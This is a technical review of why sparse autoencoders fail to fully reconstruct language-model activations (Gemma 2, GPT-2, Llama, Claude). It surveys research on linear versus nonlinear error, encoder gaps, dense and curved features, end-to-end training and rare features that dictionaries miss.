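Linear and nonlinear error are measurable, whereas absent features and introduced error are hypotheses about causes. To connect them, Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sum of n sparse features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can capture. If the dictionary has learned the m most common features, the error is

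$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i}_{\text{absent}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m} (w_i y_i - \hat w_i \hat y_i)}_{\text{introduced}} + \mathrm{Dense}(x),$$

where y<sub>i</sub> is the direction of a true feature, w<sub>i</sub> is its value, and the hats mark the dictionary's versions. They suggest that linear error consists mostly of absent features and the dense component, and nonlinear error mostly of introduced error.

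With L0 fixed, wider dictionaries had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The two parts add up to the total error (FVU). So if the nonlinear part stays flat as width increases, total error can never fall below it, and larger dictionaries of the same kind will never completely describe those layers. Engels and colleagues also extrapolated the total error to very large widths, where it levelled off above the nonlinear part, so some linear error would remain too.

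At the four other layers plotted, nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, rather than staying flat, though few SAEs were available for those layers. Nonlinear error also fell when more features could be active at once.

As defined, nonlinear error is also not direct evidence that the model represents anything nonlinearly. A linear map can predict the activation itself perfectly, so nonlinear error is, apart from its sign, the part of the SAE's output that is not a linear function of the activation. An SAE that always returns zero has no nonlinear error, and neither does one that reconstructs the activation perfectly. This dependence on the SAE's output fits the suggestion that the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error.

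Features missing from the dictionary could also contribute to nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and simulated an incomplete dictionary by leaving some of the directions out. Nonlinear error appeared although they had added no noise and the remaining features were exact. It was largest when an intermediate share of the features was missing. Nonlinear error barely changes near that peak, so a flat stretch in the error curve could also reflect features that the dictionary has not learned yet.

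A more realistic simulation favoured the paper's interpretation. It treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were activations, passed them through the SAE again, and added known amounts of noise to the input and output. The input noise stood in for the dense component and had a correlation of 0.98 with the paper's estimate of that component. The output noise stood in for introduced error and had a correlation of 0.90 with the paper's estimate of that error. The features in this simulation have a more realistic geometry than random directions, but they are all features that an SAE has already learned.

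Engels and colleagues also tested whether linear and nonlinear error differ in real models. In one test, they used a linear readout to predict a vector's squared length. This works if the vector is a sum of features at right angles to one another, each either off or on at a fixed strength, because every active feature then adds a fixed amount to the squared length. The predictions were almost perfect for the activations themselves, good for linear error, and notably worse for nonlinear error, which suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

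In the most direct test, new SAEs were trained separately on the linear and nonlinear error of an existing SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the two kinds of error were about equal in size. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. Automatically generated labels also predicted the activity of the linear-error features about 5 percentage points better than that of the nonlinear-error features. These differences are in the expected direction but small. Linear error was also very hard to reconstruct, so it can't consist only of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would capture. Leaving out either kind of error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to the size of that error.

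### How much of the error comes from the encoder

An SAE's encoder computes all its feature values in one step, and these values can give a poor reconstruction even when the dictionary contains every direction needed for an exact one. For example, the earlier dictionary has directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). If two features can be active instead of one, the activation (3, 4, 1) has dot products 3, 4, 1 and 5 with these directions, so the encoder keeps the fourth and second features. Their directions overlap, and the decoder returns (3, 8, 0), leaving an error of (0, −4, 1). Using the fourth feature at 5 and the third at 1 would have reproduced the activation exactly.

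Training can adjust the encoder to avoid this particular mistake, but not every such mistake. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves this for activations that combine up to K of N possible features in M dimensions, where K is at least 2, M is smaller than N, and the features are spread out enough for a search to recover the right values. The encoder computes its N scores linearly from M numbers, so the scores can vary in only M independent ways. The correct values vary in more ways, and applying a threshold to each score cannot correct this. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap, because the encoder uses one learned rule for all activations instead of solving for each one separately. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only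 if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return the best sparse code for each activation.

The theorem shows that a gap exists but not how large it is. It also covers every combination of up to K features, and a real model may use only a small fraction of those combinations. Engels and colleagues estimated the gap for real SAEs with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that picks features for each activation separately. They kept the published dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and allowed as many active features as the original encoder used. FVU fell by 3% to 5%, while nonlinear error hardly changed. They suspect the search mainly removed easy linear errors such as shrinkage.

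This may understate the encoder's share, because each dictionary had been trained alongside its simple encoder and may suit it. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt trained a dictionary together with a stronger encoder, which had one hidden layer, on GPT-2 small. It reached a normalized error of 0.055 with an average of 31 active features, compared with 0.061 and 36 for an ordinary SAE. The stronger encoder reduced error by about 10% while using fewer features, but most of the error remained.

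Some introduced error comes from superposition itself. Cui, Zhang and colleagues showed in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three features point in directions 120 degrees apart and have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE that is optimal in their analysis has all three directions but returns 0.3, 0 and 0, losing a quarter of the activation's squared length. A better encoder could remove this error by returning 0.4, 0.2 and 0, but those values would still be wrong, because adding the same amount to all three values leaves the activation unchanged.

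### Using earlier layers and narrower text

Engels and colleagues had more success predicting nonlinear error from other parts of the network. They predicted the error at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the three terms that make up the residual stream there: the stream at layer 19, the attention output and the MLP output. Each reconstruction explained 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. Some of what one dictionary misses is therefore present in the features of another, which could help with tracing circuits. The layer-20 reconstruction itself explained 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is partly circular because nonlinear error is computed from that reconstruction.

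Another approach is to train the dictionary on a narrower domain. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs could use all their features for medicine instead of dividing them among all subjects, as a dictionary trained on general text must. At the same L0, they explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's SAEs, and a linear map could predict less of their error.

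These results fit the idea that a good part of linear error consists of absent features. The paper describes the error that remains in the medical SAEs as smaller and more purely nonlinear. The total error was smaller, but the nonlinear FVU was higher. Because nonlinear FVU measures error as a share of the activation's variance rather than of the total error, the higher value means that the nonlinear error itself had grown. The conclusion that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features needed for a domain therefore goes beyond the evidence. A dictionary trained only on medical questions is also of little use to an auditor who doesn't know in advance which subject matters.

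### What an optimal dictionary leaves behind

Theoretical work from 2026 asks which patterns would stay in the error even if training worked perfectly. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies dictionaries with an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder. Suppose that the error contains a pattern with direction u, whose strength s varies from token to token around a mean of zero with variance σ². If the dictionary is optimal, every feature direction w must satisfy

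$$-\cos(w,u) \in \frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\,\big[\min s,\ \max s\big],$$

where the minimum and maximum cover only the tokens on which that feature is inactive, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the condition fails, changing the existing feature to absorb some of the pattern would lower the training loss.

Dorrell's example is a dictionary that has a feature for "dog" but none for "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is absent, so s is always at its minimum, which is below zero. The condition therefore fails even if the cosine between the two directions is zero, and the "dog" feature will shift to include some of the labrador direction. A pattern that varies independently of "dog" takes values both above and below its mean while "dog" is inactive, so it can stay in the error. The patterns most likely to remain are those least related to anything in the dictionary. The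 permitted interval narrows as a pattern's variance grows, which makes it harder for strong patterns to stay in the error, and widens as the penalty increases.

If the dictionary has spare features, the limit is stricter. Dorrell shows that adding a feature cannot improve an optimal dictionary once every error vector has length at most λ, the L1 penalty weight. An L1 penalty can therefore leave some error at any width, though a weaker penalty leaves less. This does not directly explain the error floor that Gao and colleagues found, because TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty.

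To check the conditions in practice, Dorrell took SAEs trained on GPT-2 small's activations on web text and applied them to other datasets. The SAEs violated the condition on errors most clearly on computer code, where features that had responded to formatting in web text responded to whitespace. An optimal dictionary for code would have captured some of what these SAEs left in the error. The conditions are necessary for optimality but not sufficient.

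A pattern can also end up in the error when the dictionary contains every direction needed to represent it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, model an activation as a fixed cue, such as the word "wait" in a chain of reasoning, plus a component of typical length b that is spread randomly over k − 1 other directions. They give the dictionary exactly the right directions and choose the best feature values under an L1 penalty of λ. On average, the squared length recovered from the spread-out component is at most

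$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

The penalty sets any value smaller than λ/2 to zero. Spreading the same total length over more directions makes each value smaller, so more of them fall below that threshold. With b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the dictionary recovers at most 48% of the component's squared length with 100 directions, about 5% with 400, and 0.3% with 900. It can still recover the cue easily, because all the cue's length lies in one direction.

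The paper calls this model stylized and uses it mainly to motivate experiments. Real activations need not contain such a component. But the theorem weakens the common inference that linear error means the dictionary is missing features. When the penalty removes the spread-out component entirely, the missing part lies in a fixed set of directions, so it would count as linear error even though the dictionary contains all of those directions.

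### Dense features, curved features and noise

Sparse dictionaries work best if a model's activations are sums of rarely active, one-dimensional features. Three competing explanations of the remaining error each drop part of that assumption.

Some features may be active too often to suit a sparse dictionary. SAEs do learn dense features, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, but researchers had suspected that these were artefacts of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B by removing the directions of an SAE's dense features from the activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the same number of ordinary features did not have this effect. Some dense features also had identifiable roles, such as tracking a token's position in its sentence or regulating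 how spread out the model's predictions are.

Dense features often came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, apparently because SAE feature values cannot be negative. In Dorrell's analysis of one-dimensional data, a variable needs two opposite features if it is active more than half the time, and only one if it is sparser. A pair can therefore represent a single direction that the model uses constantly.

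This is good evidence that activations contain dense structure, but the study examined directions that SAEs had captured and didn't measure how much of the error is dense. A single dominant direction also doesn't seem to explain most of the damage, since restoring the largest principal component helped only a little in most of the models described earlier. Engels and colleagues propose adding a small always-active channel to the SAE. If that channel removed most of the linear error with only a few directions, the case for dense features would be much stronger.

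Other features may be curved. For example, a model might represent the days of the week around a circle, which a dictionary can approximate only with straight directions. With one active feature at a time, eight evenly spaced directions leave about 5% of the squared length unexplained, and sixteen leave 1.3%. The error falls much more slowly on curved surfaces with more dimensions. With 16 dimensions, halving it would take roughly 256 times as many directions.

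In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 844 SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They measured how quickly error fell with dictionary size at each layer, and compared this with estimates of the activations' curvature and intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which they vary locally). Curvature was the best single predictor in both models. Together, curvature and intrinsic dimension explained 83% and 96% of the variance in the two models when tested on blocks of layers left out of the fit. Formulas based only on a layer's depth did worse.

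Curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together in real models, so the team also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary each separately. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest size. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

There is much less evidence about the floor itself in real models. Only six layers had SAEs of enough different sizes to estimate a constant term. Within each model, the layers with the highest constants had the highest curvature, but also the highest intrinsic dimension. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the remaining error would persist in an infinitely wide dictionary.

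Curved features could also increase the error indirectly, by using up the dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, simulated an SAE with 100 million features trained on data with one very common curved feature. The SAE kept covering the curve more finely and discovered only 3 million of the features in the data. This result depends on how much each additional direction helps compared with how quickly features become rarer. When the artificial features also varied in strength, SAEs stopped covering the curve early and the problem disappeared. Michaud and colleagues could not determine which case applies to real models.

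The remaining possible explanation is noise, which Gao and colleagues offered as the extreme case of unstructured activations. Their experiment shows that noise would produce an apparent floor, but it doesn't show that activations contain much noise. The results of Engels and colleagues count against noise as a full explanation. The squared length of random noise spread evenly over the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B would vary by only about 2% from token to token. Such noise cannot explain why some tokens have much larger errors than others, or why those tokens can be predicted from the activation. It could still add a nearly constant amount to the error on every token, which a regression that predicts differences between tokens would not detect.

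## Whether the model uses what the dictionary leaves out

The size of the reconstruction error does not reveal how much of it later layers use. The direction matters more. Let e be the error, and let g be the gradient of the next token's log-probability with respect to the activation. If the error is small, replacing the activation with its reconstruction changes that log-probability by about

$$-g\cdot e = -\|g\|\,\|e\|\cos\theta,$$

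where θ is the angle between the two vectors. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between g and a random direction has an average size of only √(2/(2048π)), or about 0.018. A random error therefore has, on average, less than 2% of the effect of an equally long error that points along the gradient.

Researchers test how much an error matters by inserting the reconstruction into the model and comparing its effect with that of another change of the same length. This test measures two kinds of damage together. In the earlier example, where overlapping features turned (3, 4, 1) into (3, 8, 0), the missing 1 is lost information, while the extra 4 is a distortion that the SAE added. Both can change the model's predictions, but only an effect from the lost information would mean that the model uses something the dictionary left out.

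### Comparison with random changes

In March 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random errors of the same length. He used residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 small and 2 million tokens of text, in passages of 128 tokens. He replaced each activation with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the activation, then ran the rest of the model. At every layer, the reconstructions changed the predictions more than the random points did. They produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence from the original predictions and raised the loss about 2 to 4 times as much.

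Gurnee ruled out shrinkage as the cause of the gap. He also ruled out errors building up over a passage, since the KL divergence was still more than twice as high when he replaced a single token's activation. A few extreme cases did not explain the average either, because the whole distribution had shifted. But the gap varied a lot between tokens. Many reconstructions raised the KL divergence about as much as a typical random point, and many others raised it far more. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

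He concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and may be missing important parts of what the model represents. He also used only passages no longer than those the SAEs had been trained on. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the same SAEs did much worse on longer passages, so tests on short text can understate the damage.

### A more natural baseline

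Gurnee had noted that his comparison might be weak because real activations do not vary equally in all directions. Suppose 10 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance. A random direction would have about 1.3% of its squared length in those 10 dimensions, while the difference between two activations would typically have about 90%. Random points may therefore do little damage because they mostly change the activation in directions where real activations hardly vary.

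GPT-2 small tolerates random changes to its activations well. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) rotated activations in random directions and found that the predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a region they called a plateau. Rotating an activation towards another real activation affected the predictions at a smaller angle. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result, because moving towards another activation also subtracts part of the original one, which is itself damaging.

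*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced two baselines without this problem. One moves the activation along the difference between two other real activations. The other uses the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Lee and Heimersheim first reproduced Gurnee's result with his own baseline. With either new baseline, the average KL divergence was generally close to that of the SAE reconstructions. At layer 6, the two divergences were nearly the same for SAEs of different sparsity. Results at other layers varied considerably, and the paper does not explain why.

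So SAE errors are not unusually harmful for their size, at least in GPT-2 small. But Gurnee's measurements are still valid, and the new baseline does not suggest that the model ignores the error. If the model represents features as directions, the difference between two activations is a combination of the model's own features, some added and some removed. An error that does about as much damage as such a change must lie largely in directions that later layers respond to.

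Other evidence suggests that a list of active features leaves out something that affects the model's computation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations built from SAE features with realistic statistics and geometry. These behaved more like real activations than simpler combinations did, but they lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. The missing property could be in the reconstruction error or in how features occur together.

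### Restoring the error in parts

Another way to find out what the model uses is to put back only part of the error. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues inserted each SAE's reconstruction together with either the linear or the nonlinear part of its error, and measured how much of the increase in loss disappeared. They found that each part raises the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though linear error perhaps accounted for slightly more than its share.

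An auditor therefore can't dismiss either part of the error as harmless, but the result doesn't show that the model uses information in both parts. If nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE's own mistakes, as Engels and colleagues suspect, restoring it helps by cancelling those mistakes.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, split the error according to its relation to the prediction. They trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, the SAE reconstructs the activation at one layer between 3 and 11, chosen by a gradient-based estimate of how much the prediction depends on each layer. They then divided the error into a part aligned with the prediction gradient and a part at right angles to it:

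$$e_{\parallel} = \frac{e\cdot g}{\|g\|^2}\,g, \qquad e_{\perp} = e - e_{\parallel}.$$

Adding each part back to the reconstruction gave the following losses. The loss for the original activation comes from the reported difference of about 0.20 nats.

| Activation passed to later layers | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction plus aligned error | 3.667 |
| Reconstruction alone | 3.778 |
| Original activation (both parts restored) | about 3.98 |
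| Reconstruction plus perpendicular error | 4.108 |

The part of the error aligned with the gradient makes up only about 0.01% of the error's squared length. The cosine between the error and the gradient averaged 0.010 in absolute value, less than the 0.018 expected for a random direction. Yet restoring the aligned part lowered the loss by 0.11 nats, an effect that an auditor who judged the error by its size would have missed.

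Restoring the perpendicular part raised the loss by 0.33 nats, so later layers did not ignore it. Zeng and colleagues conclude that their SAE improves predictions by discarding content that is locally irrelevant to them. "Locally" means that a small enough change at right angles to the gradient has no effect on the prediction, but this error was large, at about a quarter of the activation's squared length after normalization.

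Zeng and colleagues also tried a broader definition of the aligned part, adding gradients for the model's most likely next tokens. This increased the number of directions from one to four, and the results were almost the same. The perpendicular part still spans 2,044 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, so it contains nearly everything in the error, including anything the model might use in ways the gradient does not capture.

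### When a reconstruction beats the original

A reconstruction can give a lower loss than the original activation when its errors happen to help, which is why some loss-recovered scores were above 1. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small raised the probability of the right answer on some prompts and lowered it on others, but made the model worse on average.

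ScopeSAE also improved the average, in four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary TopK SAEs raised the loss at all 16 layers. Choosing the layer with the model's own top guess worked as well as choosing it with the correct next token, so the improvement did not depend on knowing the correct token.

The gain came from tokens that the model already predicted correctly, where the loss fell by 0.44 nats. On the other tokens it rose by 0.14. The reconstruction had made the model more confident in its existing predictions, which lowers the loss only when those predictions are right.

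The reconstruction matched the model's original predictions less closely than an ordinary one did. Its KL divergence from them was 495, compared with 109 for a TopK SAE at a fixed layer. (These figures are probably totals over 512-token passages, which would make them about 1 nat and 0.2 nats per token.) When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder to match the model's own predictions, the KL divergence fell to 98, but the reconstruction lost its advantage and its loss ended up 0.07 nats above the original model's. They take this as evidence that the benefit depends on directions the decoder had learned for prediction. The result also fits a simpler reading, that the reconstruction beat the model only by departing from what the model does. An auditor has to explain the predictions a model actually makes, including its mistakes, so a reconstruction that predicts better than the model is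 still inaccurate.

### Training on the model's output

If later layers use only part of an activation, an SAE could be trained to preserve that part. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) introduced end-to-end SAEs for this purpose. Their training keeps the sparsity penalty but replaces the reconstruction error with the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE.

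With the same number of active features, end-to-end SAEs raised GPT-2 small's loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. At layer 6, an ordinary SAE needed 69 active features per token to keep the increase to about 0.145 nats, while an end-to-end SAE needed 28. Ordinary SAEs apparently use many of their active features for variation that hardly affects the output, which leaves fewer for the information the model uses.

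The main objection is that the same output can come from different computation. With end-to-end SAEs inserted, activations at later layers were much further from the originals than with ordinary SAEs. Training again from a different random start also produced quite different features, so many dictionaries can give nearly the same predictions. Braun and colleagues responded by adding a penalty for changes at later layers. Slightly simplified, the new training loss is

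$$\mathrm{KL} + \phi\,\|f(x)\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{k>l}\big\|\hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)}\big\|^2,$$

where l is the SAE's layer, n is the number of later layers, and x̂<sup>(k)</sup> is the activation at layer k when the SAE is in place. The weights φ and β set the strength of the two penalties. An SAE trained this way needed 37 active features for a rise of 0.125 nats. It learned similar features from different random starts, and activations at the later layers were about as close to the originals as with an ordinary SAE.

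End-to-end training leaves a large error at the SAE's own layer, in directions that have little effect on the model's output. Lee and Heimersheim tested how far this holds by pushing activations increasingly far along the error's direction. With end-to-end SAEs, the predictions changed little until the push reached a length of about 50, and then changed steeply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average, so 50 is well within the normal range of variation. Pushing activations along end-to-end features also affected the output no more than pushing them along ordinary SAE features, although one might expect a larger effect if end-to-end training had found the directions that matter most.

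SAEs can get much of the benefit of end-to-end training without using it throughout. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction error, then added KL divergence to the objective for the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20% to 50% of the gap between the model's loss with the SAE and its original loss. On Gemma 2 2B, this method matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels.

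Very simple corrections gave more than half of the improvement. One limited the change in the SAE's weights to rank 2, so that each weight matrix could change along only two directions. Another applied a small linear map to the SAE's output without changing the SAE, and gave about 60% of the improvement. Combining methods added little, which suggests that they all correct the same error.

The linear map also helps to separate lost information from distortion. It receives only the reconstruction, so it cannot restore anything the SAE dropped unless that can be inferred from the remaining features. The part of the loss that the map recovers must therefore come mainly from the SAE distorting information it kept.

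Lower loss did not consistently make the features more useful. Karvonen found that fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs better at representing known concepts with single features but worse at removing spurious correlations from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, and not in a consistent direction. SAEs trained end to end for the whole of training scored notably lower on several tests than other SAEs with a similar loss, which again suggests that different features can produce the same predictions.

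### Adapting the model to the dictionary

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) kept the SAE fixed and adapted the model to it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small trainable correction to each frozen weight matrix W, so that Wx becomes Wx + ABx, where A and B are thin matrices. Chen et al. trained A and B so that the model's predictions with the SAE inserted would match those of the original model.

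With 15 million tokens of training, this closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap for the Gemma Scope SAEs tested, leaving a gap of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. In one experiment, adapting only the layer immediately after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers. The method also helped when several SAEs were inserted at once. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, adaptation reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats.

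The Gemma Scope results put a rough limit on how much of the rise in loss is due to information the SAEs discard. Each SAE replaces the whole residual stream at its layer, and only later layers were adapted, so the adapted layers received only the SAE's reconstructions. At least 30% to 55% of the rise in loss was therefore recoverable from what the SAE had kept. At most the other 45% to 70% came from lost information, and probably less, because the corrections were still improving when training stopped. These figures are averages, however, and the loss got worse on 37% of tokens.

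Adapting the model also changes what is being explained, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may be unacceptable for some purposes. They reply that their training brings the model with an SAE closer to the original model, and that its activations after the SAE also moved slightly closer to the original ones. That is a good answer for someone who wants to run a model with an SAE in place.

It is less convincing for an audit of the original model, because adapted layers can compensate for what the dictionary misses. Suppose a dictionary always drops the third number in an activation, and this number is usually a quarter of the second, as in (3, 4, 1). An adapted layer can learn to estimate the missing number as a quarter of the second. The loss then recovers, although the dictionary still has no feature for the third number. The estimate fails only on unusual inputs where the third number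 isn't a quarter of the second, and those may be the ones an auditor most needs to understand.

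## Rare features that dictionaries never learn

Interpretability researchers use "dark matter" in two senses. Engels and colleagues mean the variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained, while others mean features so rare that no dictionary has an entry for them. Missing these rare features hardly affects the average error. If each accounted for a tenth of the variance on one token in a million, missing ten thousand of them would raise a dictionary's FVU by only about 0.1 percentage points.

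### The argument for a hundred times more features

Chris Olah of Anthropic has argued that the missing features may far outnumber the ones that dictionaries have found. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, he discussed a dictionary of 13 million features for Claude. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah presumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, which suggested that Claude has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contained.

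The hundredfold figure is inferred from the observed neighbourhood features and Claude's observed knowledge. It assumes that Claude has a separate feature for each café and street, and that San Francisco is typical of the rest of Claude's knowledge. Claude might instead represent a café by combining more common features, such as a city, a kind of business and a name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which describes Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, makes a similar point about New York City. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify it. If Claude works this way, a dictionary could reconstruct its representation of a café without an entry for that café.

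A model's activations seem to have room for that many features. *SynthSAEBench* contains 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions, and the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15. The paper estimates that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Geometry therefore doesn't rule out Olah's estimate, but it isn't evidence for it either.

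### Why dictionaries favour common concepts

Training gives dictionary entries to the concepts that reduce the average error most. Ignoring any sparsity penalty, an entry for a concept reduces the mean squared error by about

$$p\,a^2,$$

where p is the share of tokens on which the concept is active and a is the length of the vector that represents it. Suppose a dictionary has one spare entry. A concept of length 1 that is active on one token in 1,000 would reduce the error by 0.001. A concept of length 10 that is active on one token in a million would reduce it by only 0.0001. The common concept gets the entry, even though the rare one contributes a hundred times as much squared length when it is active.

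Templeton and colleagues measured how closely a concept's frequency is related to whether a dictionary has a feature for it. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, although only about 12 million entries in the largest were still in use after training. They looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt that named it, took the five most active features and had Claude describe what each one responds to. A human rater then judged whether any of the descriptions specifically identified the concept.

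Elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The other categories showed the same pattern, with similar frequency thresholds. For all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of entries in use. For the largest dictionary, that is about one mention per 12 million tokens.

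Extrapolating this rule, Templeton and colleagues expect that a dictionary would need about a billion entries in use to represent a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. The training data may have to grow too. If each feature must appear a fixed number of times in the training text for an SAE to learn it, learning a hundred times as many features would take a hundred times as much text.

The measurement behind this rule is rough. Templeton and colleagues counted mentions of a concept by searching for a word with a space on either side, which overcounts words with several meanings, such as "lead". They also checked only the five most active features, so they could have missed a weaker feature for the same concept. Some gaps were still clear. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list every borough and name dozens of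 streets in many of them.

It is also unclear whether the threshold depends on a concept's frequency in the dictionaries' training text or in the model's. The two texts were very similar, so the study could not separate their effects. If the dictionaries' text matters, adding examples of a concept to it should help the dictionary learn that concept. If the model's text matters, the model may have no separate feature for the concept, and extra examples in the dictionaries' text would not create one.

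*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that frequency also matters in image models. None of the four images retrieved for the rare label "purple underparts" showed that trait. But it also found that larger dictionaries matched more concepts even when untrained, because more entries produce more chance matches. Anyone counting the concepts a large dictionary covers should therefore compare the result with an untrained dictionary of the same size.

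### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers test recovery on artificial activations built from known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The most common feature was active in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Each activation had 20 active features on average. Each SAE had 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active features, so it had room for every true feature.

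All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. However, three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features:

- JumpReLU SAEs.
- BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active features across a batch of activations instead of in each one.
- Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct activations by itself.

The TopK SAE was the exception, recovering 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. At these frequencies, the rarest half of the features account for about 0.7% of all feature activity, so an SAE loses almost no explained variance by ignoring them.

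In a second version of the test, all the features were equally common. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them (counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match), but the BatchTopK SAE found only 3 of the 3,200, though it still explained about 67% of the variance. The paper suggests that a strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative representations that reconstruct the data equally well. The clearest evidence about rarity is the TopK SAE's fall from 99.9% to 43%, since the other types failed even without rare features.

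This test was also crowded, because 20 active features in only 100 dimensions interfere heavily with one another. *SynthSAEBench* is less crowded and more realistic, with features that are correlated and arranged in hierarchies, such as "dog" under "animal". It recommends a dictionary of 4,096 entries for 16,384 true features, on the expectation that real dictionaries are also too small. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that a dictionary of this size learns roughly the 4,096 most common features and misses the other 12,288.

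The SAEs made mistakes even on the features they matched. The best type of SAE detected when those features were active with an F1 score of about 0.88 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, scored 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information in a simple form, but the SAEs did not separate it as cleanly.

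Missing features can also distort the entries a dictionary does learn, because a dictionary with too few entries can reduce its error by mixing several correlated features into one entry. Good reconstruction did not prevent this on SynthSAEBench. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite poor reconstruction.

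### Features with holes in them

A dictionary's entry for a concept can also stay off in some cases where the concept is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. It happens when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

The sparsity penalty causes some dictionary entries to stay off when their feature is present. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. If each vector has its own entry, both entries are active and their values add up to 2 in the L1 penalty. If the "short" entry instead points along the sum of the two vectors, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The "starts with S" entry then stays off for "short" but still works for other words. Both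 arrangements reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower penalty, and no measure of reconstruction error can detect the missing activation.

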